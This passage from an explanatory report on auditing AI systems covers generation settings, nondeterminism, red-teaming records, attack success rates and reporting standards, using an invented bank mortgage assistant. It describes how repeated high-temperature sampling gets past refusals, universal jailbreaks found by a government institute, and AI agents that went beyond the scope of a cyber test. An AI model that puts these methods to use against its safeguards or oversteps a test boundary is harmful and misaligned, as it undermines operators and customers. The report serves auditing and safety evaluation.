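Personal data is a stronger reason for secrecy, but mainly for the assembled prompt. The bank could publish a template with blanks without revealing anything about its customers, while the assembled prompt might contain someone's income and debts. Assembled prompts need restricted access and a deletion date. The bank could keep the template hash, document numbers and list of tools for longer than the customer's own words. After those words were deleted, an auditor could still establish which instructions were in force but could no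 longer replay the conversation.

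## Generation settings and reproducibility

To replay the mortgage customer's question, an auditor needs the generation settings as well as the model and the prompt. The same model can answer the same prompt differently, partly because of these settings and partly by chance.

### How a model picks its next token

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, that token's probability is

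pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant how to hide debts from the underwriters. For simplicity, assume the model can only refuse or comply, and that refusing has a score 3 higher than complying. At temperature T, the probability that the model complies is then 1/(1 + exp(3/T)).

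| Temperature | Probability of compliance | Expected cases in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | about 250 |
| 1 | 4.7% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 18.2% | about 18,200 |

If the bank tested the assistant at 0.5 and released it at 1, it would underestimate the problem by a factor of 19, even though the model and the prompt were the same. Auditors therefore need the settings to interpret a safety result.

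The first few tokens of an answer often determine whether the model refuses. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of one model's 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of the model's answers to requests it refused under greedy decoding departed from the greedy opening within four tokens.

Most systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing the next token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p. In the example, refusal has a probability of 95.3% at temperature 1, so a top-p of 0.95 leaves only refusal and the model never complies. A top-p of 0.99 keeps both options. At temperature 2, a top-p of 0.95 also keeps both if the software applies the temperature first.

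Developers recommend different cut-offs for different models. Howard and colleagues list, for example, a default top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20 for Qwen2.5, and a top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 64 for Google's Gemma 4 models. At temperature 2 with the default cut-off for Llama 3.1, 99.97% of that model's answers were unusable text, so the researchers switched to another method. An auditor who knows only that a test ran at temperature 2 cannot tell whether the answers were coherent enough to measure safety.

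### Settings to record

The table lists what a test report should contain. The operator needs the same information for the live system, with the date and time of each change.

| Setting | What it controls | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | How strongly the software favours likely tokens | The value, even if it is the default |
| Sampling cut-offs and penalties | Which tokens remain available, and how much repetition costs | Top-p, top-k and any penalties |
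| Length limit | The longest answer allowed | The limit, and how many answers reached it |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through before answering | The level, and any limit on reasoning tokens |
| Seed | The sequence of random draws | The value, or a note that the service accepts none |
| Attempts | How many answers the testers collected per prompt | The number, and whether they counted the average, the majority or any single failure |
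| Tool budget | How many tool calls, or how much time, an agent may use | The limits, and the tools on offer |
| Serving software and hardware | How the computer carries out the calculations | Software versions, type and number of processors, number format, batch size |

The number of attempts can matter as much as the temperature. In the example at temperature 1, a single attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time, but someone who asks ten times has a 38% chance of at least one success. The length limit can also distort a result by cutting off an affordability warning at the end of the assistant's answer.

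A logged setting shows what the operator requested, but the provider may not have applied it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page warns that supported parameters differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and ignores any values a customer sends. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one way of setting the reasoning effort for Claude 4.6 and newer models. If a bank used Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter in May 2026 and set the reasoning effort that way, its logs might show a temperature of zero and a high reasoning effort, neither of which took effect. The auditor should compare the logged settings with the provider's documentation for that model and date.

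Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gives a good example of a settings record. It lists the serving software versions, graphics processor type, batch size, temperatures, seeds, cut-offs and 512-token limit, along with the settings of the two models that judged the answers. Larsen also reports using no special options for making results repeatable. One judge ran at its provider's default temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same answer differently on different runs.

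### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so in theory it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this in September 2025. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

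The cause is a combination of rounding and batching. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher, and every later token depends on that choice.

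Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order varies mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can alter the assistant's answer. Many engineers had believed that the order varied because a graphics processor runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time.

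The researchers then used batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Later work has reduced this overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead, which DeepSeek uses in both training and deployment. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding as a lower-overhead method. This works because common kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, provided the total batch size stays the same.

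*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that greedy answers changed with the number and version of graphics processors as well as with batch size, so all three should be held constant. The effect was greatest in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a fixed order of addition that gives identical results on different numbers of processors.

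A seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities from which the software draws, so answers can still differ between runs with the same seed. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promised only "mostly deterministic" answers to customers who kept the seed and all other settings the same. OpenAI also returned a "system fingerprint", a code for the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration behind each answer. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* page warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint match. An auditor should still ask for logged fingerprints, because a different fingerprint means that something in the request or the provider's system changed.

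### How often refusals change

Different wording matters little to a safety auditor unless it changes whether the model complies or refuses. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batch size alone could turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse, at temperature zero. Across three small models, automated scoring found that 0.51% of safety results changed. Kadadekar then read 63 suspected changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a new decision. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although it rests on one person's judgement.

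In a follow-up, automated scoring gave rates from 0% to 2.39% across 15 models. Kadadekar also reran 55 suspected cases, of which 22 changed again with standard software and none changed with batch-invariant kernels. Batching can therefore affect refusals, but it rarely did in these tests, which did not include large models.

Random sampling has a much greater effect. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A Claude model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 combinations. The next table shows how many received more than one label when only the seed changed.

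| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The judge caused some of these changes. In at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature zero, the five answers were identical and only the labels differed. Many others were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of unstable requests across all 20 combinations fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

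Instability also varied by type of request. In a closer analysis of Llama, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of those about self-harm were. An average can hide such differences, so an auditor should ask for results by type of request as well as the overall rate. Across the four models, decisions were least consistent at temperature 1.0. Full compliance was also rarest at that setting, perhaps because more of the answers were incoherent.

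Newer models have the same weakness. Howard and colleagues took requests that seven models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, had refused under greedy decoding, and sampled ten answers to each. Between 3% and 17% of the requests received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal at temperature 1, and between 15% and 38% did at temperature 2. Some of these requests were harmless and the model had refused them by mistake, so the figures overstate the danger.

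Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, asked one small model the same questions 100 times each. It gave unsafe or otherwise faulty answers 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater also compared four models. Some scored similarly on three answers per prompt, but their failure rates differed by up to a factor of two when more answers were sampled. For most prompts, estimates of the failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 answers.

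Larsen's figures suggest that fewer answers may be enough. At temperature zero, one answer from Llama matched the majority of five in 98.7% of cases. At temperature 1.0, one answer matched in 90.3% of cases and three answers in 94.8%. But the two studies measured different things. A few answers can show what a model usually does, while an auditor needs many more to estimate how often it fails.

### Three faults at Anthropic

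An infrastructure fault can also change a model's behaviour, even when the weights, prompt and requested settings stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Models affected | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix released from 4 September | Poorer answers |
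| Wrong configuration on some servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September at the latest | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug in the selection of tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Likely tokens sometimes lost |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so a few people had a much worse experience than average.

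The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting that should always choose it. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic's account gives the date of the change as both 25 and 26 August, so an auditor would need the deployment log to determine which answers it could have affected.

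Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The company has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its production systems.

An auditor testing from outside would probably have missed the routing fault in its early weeks. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a test of 100 independent requests has only a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request. Requests from a single session would be less informative because they would tend to reach the same server. The bank could improve its chances of finding the fault by spreading test requests over different accounts and times. But to investigate one customer's complaint, it would need the provider's record of which server handled the request.

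### Repeating a test

An auditor who repeats a safety test should start with the answers the testers stored. Scoring them again, with the original judge and instructions, shows how much of the result depends on the scoring. This needs no access to the tested model. The studies by Larsen and Kadadekar show that scoring errors can be large enough to matter.

The auditor then draws a random sample of the prompts and runs them again with the recorded settings. Unless the testers used deterministic software, the new answers will not match the old ones word for word, so the auditor compares the failure rates. The auditor should set the acceptable difference between the two rates before the rerun, because anyone who has seen the result can choose a difference to fit it.

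Suppose the bank put 1,000 harmful requests to the assistant once each and recorded 40 unsafe answers, a rate of 4%. The auditor reruns a random 500. If nothing has changed, chance alone should keep the difference between the two rates below the following limit about 95% of the time:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is 0.04, n₁ is 1,000 and n₂ is 500, which gives 2.1 percentage points. A result of 5% would be consistent with the bank's record, while 7% would need an explanation. With only 100 requests, the limit would be 4.0 points, and the auditor would have to accept a rate almost twice as high as the recorded one. The formula assumes one answer per request, because several answers to the same request tend to resemble each other and so add less information than answers to the same number of new requests. The formula also works poorly for very rare failures, which call for an upper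 confidence bound.

Changed settings can also cause a difference above the limit, so such a difference does not prove that the bank misreported its results or that the provider switched models. The auditor should first check the settings the service actually applied, then look for changes in the service's software and hardware.

If the bank runs the model itself, the auditor can apply a stricter check. Testers can produce their results with batch-invariant kernels, which make the software deterministic, so the same set-up should give the auditor identical answers. Matching answers confirm that the record is accurate, but the system customers use may have different kernels and busier servers. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the live service's kernels and batch size, and including ordinary questions to show whether a change affects safety in particular or the model's answers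 in general.

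## Red-teaming records

A fixed list of harmful requests, like the one the bank's auditor reran, covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of. Red teamers, who may be people or programs, try to make a system behave in harmful or forbidden ways. They can adapt to the system and look for failures that nobody has listed. This freedom makes their results hard to interpret later, because two teams can test the same assistant for the same risk in almost entirely different ways. An auditor therefore needs to know how a team searched as well as what it found.

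Security testers who break into computer networks with the owner's permission have a strong tradition of reporting. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams have not yet matched it and often lack clear procedures for reporting and disclosure.

### Records of the campaign

A campaign is one planned round of red teaming. Its record should show what the team tested and how thoroughly. The table gives invented entries for a campaign the bank might have run on its mortgage assistant in June.

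| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the system, and what counts as success | Applicants who want to deceive underwriters; success means usable advice |
| Instructions | The full text the testers received | Two-page brief with six examples |
| Testers | Number, expertise and ties to the developer | Three security contractors and a former underwriter |
| Time and budget | Hours, number of attempts, computing cost | 120 hours over two weeks |
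| Version | Model, prompt template and settings | Version 14, template pt-33, live settings |
| Safeguards | Which filters and monitors were on | Input filter on, account monitoring off |
| Access and boundaries | What testers could see, and what they had to leave alone | Template visible; no real customer accounts |
| Stopping rule | What ends the campaign | 120 hours, whatever the result |

Red-teaming records should include the instructions given to the attackers, because they affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, including their length and how narrowly they named the risk. They then turned five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had one model use each version to attack five models, including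 itself. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions explicitly defined harm and 18.7% when they did not.

Some of these gaps may reflect other differences between the five originals, since the researchers did not vary examples and definitions separately. They did vary the type of harm, and changing it altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it.

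Auditors need the entry on safeguards to interpret a finding. OpenAI has given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It has also switched off selected protections so that the institute could look for weaknesses in one layer of the system at a time. But a successful attack on a model without its guardrails does not show that an ordinary customer could do the same.

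Test boundaries matter most when the tester is an AI agent. In July 2026 the institute began a cybersecurity evaluation with live internet access and with the safety classifiers of OpenAI's model turned off. According to OpenAI, the institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The task prompt had named the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, so investigators could compare the agents' actions with a written boundary.

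Teams should set the stopping rule before they start. A team that keeps fixing problems and testing until a week passes without new ones can always finish on a clean result. Stopping too early also loses information. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears, because they leave open whether anyone could use it.

### Records of each attempt

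The campaign record gives the context, but an auditor needs a log of individual attempts to recalculate the results. An entry might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempt and time | RT-0417, 11 June, 14:32 UTC |
| Input | Full conversation, in a restricted archive |
| Output | Full text and any tool calls, in the same archive |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, limit of 400 tokens, template hash |
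| Scorer | Automated judge, then the former underwriter |
| Verdict | Judge: refusal. Underwriter: success |
| Severity | High, because a customer could act on the advice |
| Related attempts | Rewording of RT-0409 |

Some commercial tools already collect most of this. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that logs each prompt and response with the scorer's evaluation, the timing and the model identifier. The platform records each successful attack as a finding, assigns it one of five severity levels, and links it to the full conversation.

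A red-teaming log should include failed attempts as well as findings, because nobody can calculate a success rate without them. It should also keep the complete outputs, and every verdict when scorers disagree. In one study, the automated judge counted some outputs as successful attacks even though they contained only control markers. The researchers could filter these out because they had the outputs.

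### Attack success rates

Teams often summarise a campaign as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the figure usually gives the share of goals that testers achieved and not the share of attacks that worked. A goal might be to obtain advice on hiding debts from an underwriter. If each attempt has probability p of success and the team counts the goal as achieved after any success in K independent attempts, the expected rate is

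1 − (1 − p)^K

A team can therefore raise the rate by trying more often. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% is based on 392 answers to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the 31% is based on a single answer to each. If each answer has even a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers give a 98% chance of at least one harmful answer.

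They also sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model without using any attack method. The creators of this request set had reported that 31% succeeded when each was asked once. When the model answered each request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best attack method in the creators' comparison had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts. Different judges scored the two results, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition may account for much of the apparent success of a sophisticated attack.

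OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for repeated attempts in one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get a model past its safeguards. For each number of attempts n, it reports how often the model gave no unsafe help in any of them. For malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages, the card instead gives an average, with Astra resisting them in 99.79% of queries. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if attempts were independent and equally likely to work.

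The grader affects the rate too. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The recorded rate R will on average be

R = tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, yet it records 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The systems are equally safe, but the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

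An auditor can correct for this by asking people to label a random sample of outputs from each system, estimating t and f from the labels, and rearranging the formula:

α = (R − f)/(t − f)

Both systems in the example then come out at 50%. The correction is unreliable when t and f are close, because the judge is then hardly better than guessing.

The requests themselves are also worth reading, because a model that answers them may score badly without having done anything wrong. The set of 160 included ten on political activities, all supposedly forbidden by OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly allowed.

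### Campaigns with no successes

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the auditor can calculate how far above. If every attempt independently has probability p of success, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

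Any higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one success. For 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%. For large n, it is approximately 3/n.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The bound applies to a single attempt. At a rate of 1%, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

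The bound also depends on the attempts being independent, but red teamers often reword an idea many times. If the 300 attempts were ten ideas in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeeded or failed together, the team would in effect have made ten attempts, and the bound would be 26%.

Most real campaigns fall between these extremes. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per idea and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 to 1. With 30 wordings and a ρ of 0.2, the 300 attempts count as about 44, and the bound is 6.6%. The auditor cannot estimate ρ from a campaign with no successes, because every result is the same, and has to use an earlier campaign instead. This is one reason to log which attempts are rewordings of others.

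The judge can miss successes as well. If it recognises only 76% of them, the 1% bound rises to about 1.3%.

The bound describes only the attacks that this team would make, so no adjustment to the formula can make up for weak testers. A more skilled attacker may succeed far more often. When Feffer and colleagues replaced their small attacking model with a leading commercial one, success rates rose overall against the same targets. The Decoder reports that, in tests of GPT-5.5, experts at the AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. A less skilled team might have recorded thousands of failed attacks against the same model. The auditor can get some idea of a team's skill by having it attack an older version with known weaknesses and counting how many it finds.

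### From a finding to a retest

In attempt RT-0417, the assistant told a tester how to leave a debt out of a mortgage application. The record should let an auditor follow this finding until the bank closes it.

The engineers first repeat the conversation 50 times and get harmful advice in 31 of the runs, which shows that the failure recurs. They then look for the cause by removing parts of the prompt template one at a time, as xAI did with Grok's instructions. Removing the line "Help customers present their finances in the best light" eliminates most of the failures.

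The bank could now add the tester's key phrase to the input filter or rewrite the instruction. Both fixes would block the original conversation, so repeating it cannot distinguish between them. The retest therefore also needs new wordings, written by people who have not seen the fix, and requests that should fail for the same underlying reason. These invented results show the difference.

| Test | Before the fix | Phrase blocked | Instruction rewritten |
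|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation, 50 repeats: harmful answers | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 new wordings: harmful answers | 38 | 35 | 2 |
| 100 requests to hide other facts, such as a job loss: harmful answers | 29 | 30 | 3 |
| 100 honest questions about debts: wrongful refusals | 1 | 14 | 2 |

Blocking the phrase stopped the recorded attack but almost no others, and it made the assistant less useful to honest customers. Rewriting the instruction removed most of the weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise asks organisations to verify that their fixes do not introduce new problems. It calls red teaming without this follow-up a "performative exercise".

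The retest has to cover the version customers will use. After the institute found the jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue then prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The updates may well have worked, but an auditor with only this record should list the finding as fixed but not retested.

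For the next model, OpenAI promises in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) to "reproduce, mitigate and retest" reported jailbreaks. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before that model's release. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. This suggests that the fixes addressed individual attacks more than a shared cause.

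OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra included attacks found in earlier testing. To check whether Astra had learned more than the attacks in its training data, the company also ran a set of jailbreak tests in which half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not produced any of that data. An auditor should ask for separate results for each half, since a model that had only learned to recognise familiar attacks would do worse on the unfamiliar ones.

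### Published summaries and raw records

Outsiders usually see only a few pages about red-teaming in a system card. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* says that many campaigns are conducted privately and produce only terse summaries, which leave little or no way to reproduce the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly says that when outside evaluators' reports give little detail, readers cannot assess the evidence behind the conclusions.

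| Question | With a published summary | With raw records |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team test the released version? | Compare version names, if the summary gives them | Compare the version and hashes logged with each attempt |
| Is the success rate correct? | Check the definition and the arithmetic | Recount the attempts and score the outputs again |
| How varied were the attacks? | Rely on the developer's description | Group the rewordings and count distinct ideas |
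| Did the fix work? | Rely on the developer's statement | Repeat the original attack and try new ones |
| Did the developer leave out bad results? | Look for gaps between the stated plan and the results | Compare the full log with the published figures |

The GPT-5.6 card states that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is a large effort, but the figure does not show how many different ideas the search covered.

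Comparisons between models need similar care. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Astra card, attacking models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower. If the 91.5% comes from such prompts, the comparison favours Astra. Someone with the raw records could check which model each prompt was written to defeat.

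A summary can also contain mistakes that readers are unlikely to find. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. The card's change log discloses the error, which is good practice, but outsiders could hardly have found it without the settings of the original run.

### Audit Cards and STREAM

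In April 2025, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues) proposed a checklist of what published reports on any kind of AI evaluation, including red teaming, should contain. The checklist asks evaluators to state their justifications, assumptions and limitations. It also covers six kinds of context, such as who the auditors were, what access they had and who paid them.

The researchers scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. A report got 2 points for comprehensive information on an item, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

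| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| Scope and goal of the evaluation | 1.25 |
| Method | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Identity and expertise of the auditors | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, such as how the auditors were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The reports were weakest on the items readers need to interpret a red-teaming campaign that found no problems. Only seven specified the evaluators' resources, such as their level of access, computing power or time. None stated what would make its results obsolete, such as further fine-tuning. Reporting also varied within a single company. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44.

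These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report that admitted it had no outside review, and justified this, could score full marks for that item. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that their three-point scale is crude, that completing a card takes time evaluators may not have, and that a card cannot prove its contents are true.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a narrower and more detailed standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, agreement between graders, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

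*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three reports chosen partly for their detail, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but individual tests were documented much less fully. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met at least part of only five of the 19 criteria that applied to it. No report gave an example question, full details of how testers brought out the model's abilities, or the conditions that would have disproved its conclusions.

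Such details can change a result. In one virology test, an easier answer format hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59% when the test asked for a single correct answer, but o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when the test's creators later required all the correct answers to each question.

STREAM's first version excludes red teaming. Many of its criteria would suit a red-teaming report, but a developer using them would need to add the stopping rule, the number of attempts per goal and the outcome of any retests.

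More recent figures also concern benchmarks. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, an online collection of reported results, 78% of the results leave out at least one detail of the test's set-up, most often the limit on output length or the settings for choosing tokens. None of these projects counted how many developers keep a log of every red-teaming attempt.

### Evidence of safety or only of faults

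A single recorded failure shows that a fault exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and most of their criticism of success rates does not apply to it. The disagreement is over what a campaign shows when it finds little or nothing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a lack of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. Feffer and colleagues add that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were not asked to look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) finds that accounts of what developers did about their findings were often vague, and warns that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process". In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's own red team acknowledges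 widespread scepticism about current red-teaming efforts.

Developers nevertheless cite red teaming as evidence of safety, as OpenAI does when it calls Astra much more robust than its predecessor. Measurements of effort provide the best support for this use. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed by a factor of 40 in the expert effort needed to find a jailbreak in some categories of request. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so it does not treat any of them as secure. But if skilled testers need 40 times as much effort, attackers with similar skills probably do too, and some will give up.

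Effort is a better measure than the absence of findings, but it goes out of date. Once someone shares a working attack, others can use it without repeating the effort. Gomez and colleagues rate assurance from testing the model itself as the fastest to degrade, because new jailbreaks and prompting methods keep appearing.

An auditor can therefore accept a claim limited to the campaign, such as "four testers with this expertise found no way to obtain such advice in 120 hours in June", but the record would not support the claim that customers cannot misuse the assistant. OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section of the Astra card six days after publication, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

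### Keeping and sharing attack material

The records that allow an auditor to check such a claim are dangerous because they can contain working attacks and the harmful information those attacks produced. Reading them can also distress staff. Feffer and colleagues report that their review exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

Deleting the material would remove the danger, but the bank could no longer repeat an old attack after each update, and nobody could rescore the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because earlier researchers had not logged their data in enough detail to reanalyse.

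Restricted sharing is the usual compromise. Feffer and colleagues publish shortened examples and withhold the full set of attacks and responses from the public. Researchers and the safety teams of affected developers can request the full set, and the developers of the five target models will receive notice before any release. When instructions are too sensitive to print, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing them along the thirteen dimensions. STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of a public report if an independent third party sees them and provides a statement for the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from several governments' AI institutes published by Canada's industry department (ISED), also recommends selective disclosure.

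A company could abuse these arrangements to hide poor testing, so readers need to see where it has removed something. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers of such a report cannot tell whether a short account reflects a brief test or heavy redaction. The bank could mark each omission, give the reason for it, and name an independent reader who has seen the missing text.

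The bank's risk staff could have open access to the verdicts, settings and hashes, while the inputs and outputs stay in an archive that auditors consult in a secure room. The restrictions should stay in place after the bank fixes a fault, because an attack that no longer works on the mortgage assistant may still work on other products built on the same base model. For the same reason, the bank should report the attack privately to the model's supplier.

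## Monitoring dashboards, logs and incident records

Red teaming lasts a limited time, so the operator also monitors the system after release, while customers use it. Monitoring software logs conversations, searches them for problems and plots the results on a dashboard. An auditor can use the dashboard to decide where to look, but needs the underlying records to judge whether its figures are right.

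### From a conversation to a dashboard figure

Suppose the bank's dashboard for May shows unsuitable advice in 0.15% of BankGPT's conversations, with a green light beside the figure. The table uses invented numbers to trace that figure from the customer to the manager who reads it.

| Step | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Customers hold 400,000 conversations in May | Monitoring may not cover every channel |
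| Log | The server records each conversation | An overloaded server may drop records or cut long ones short |
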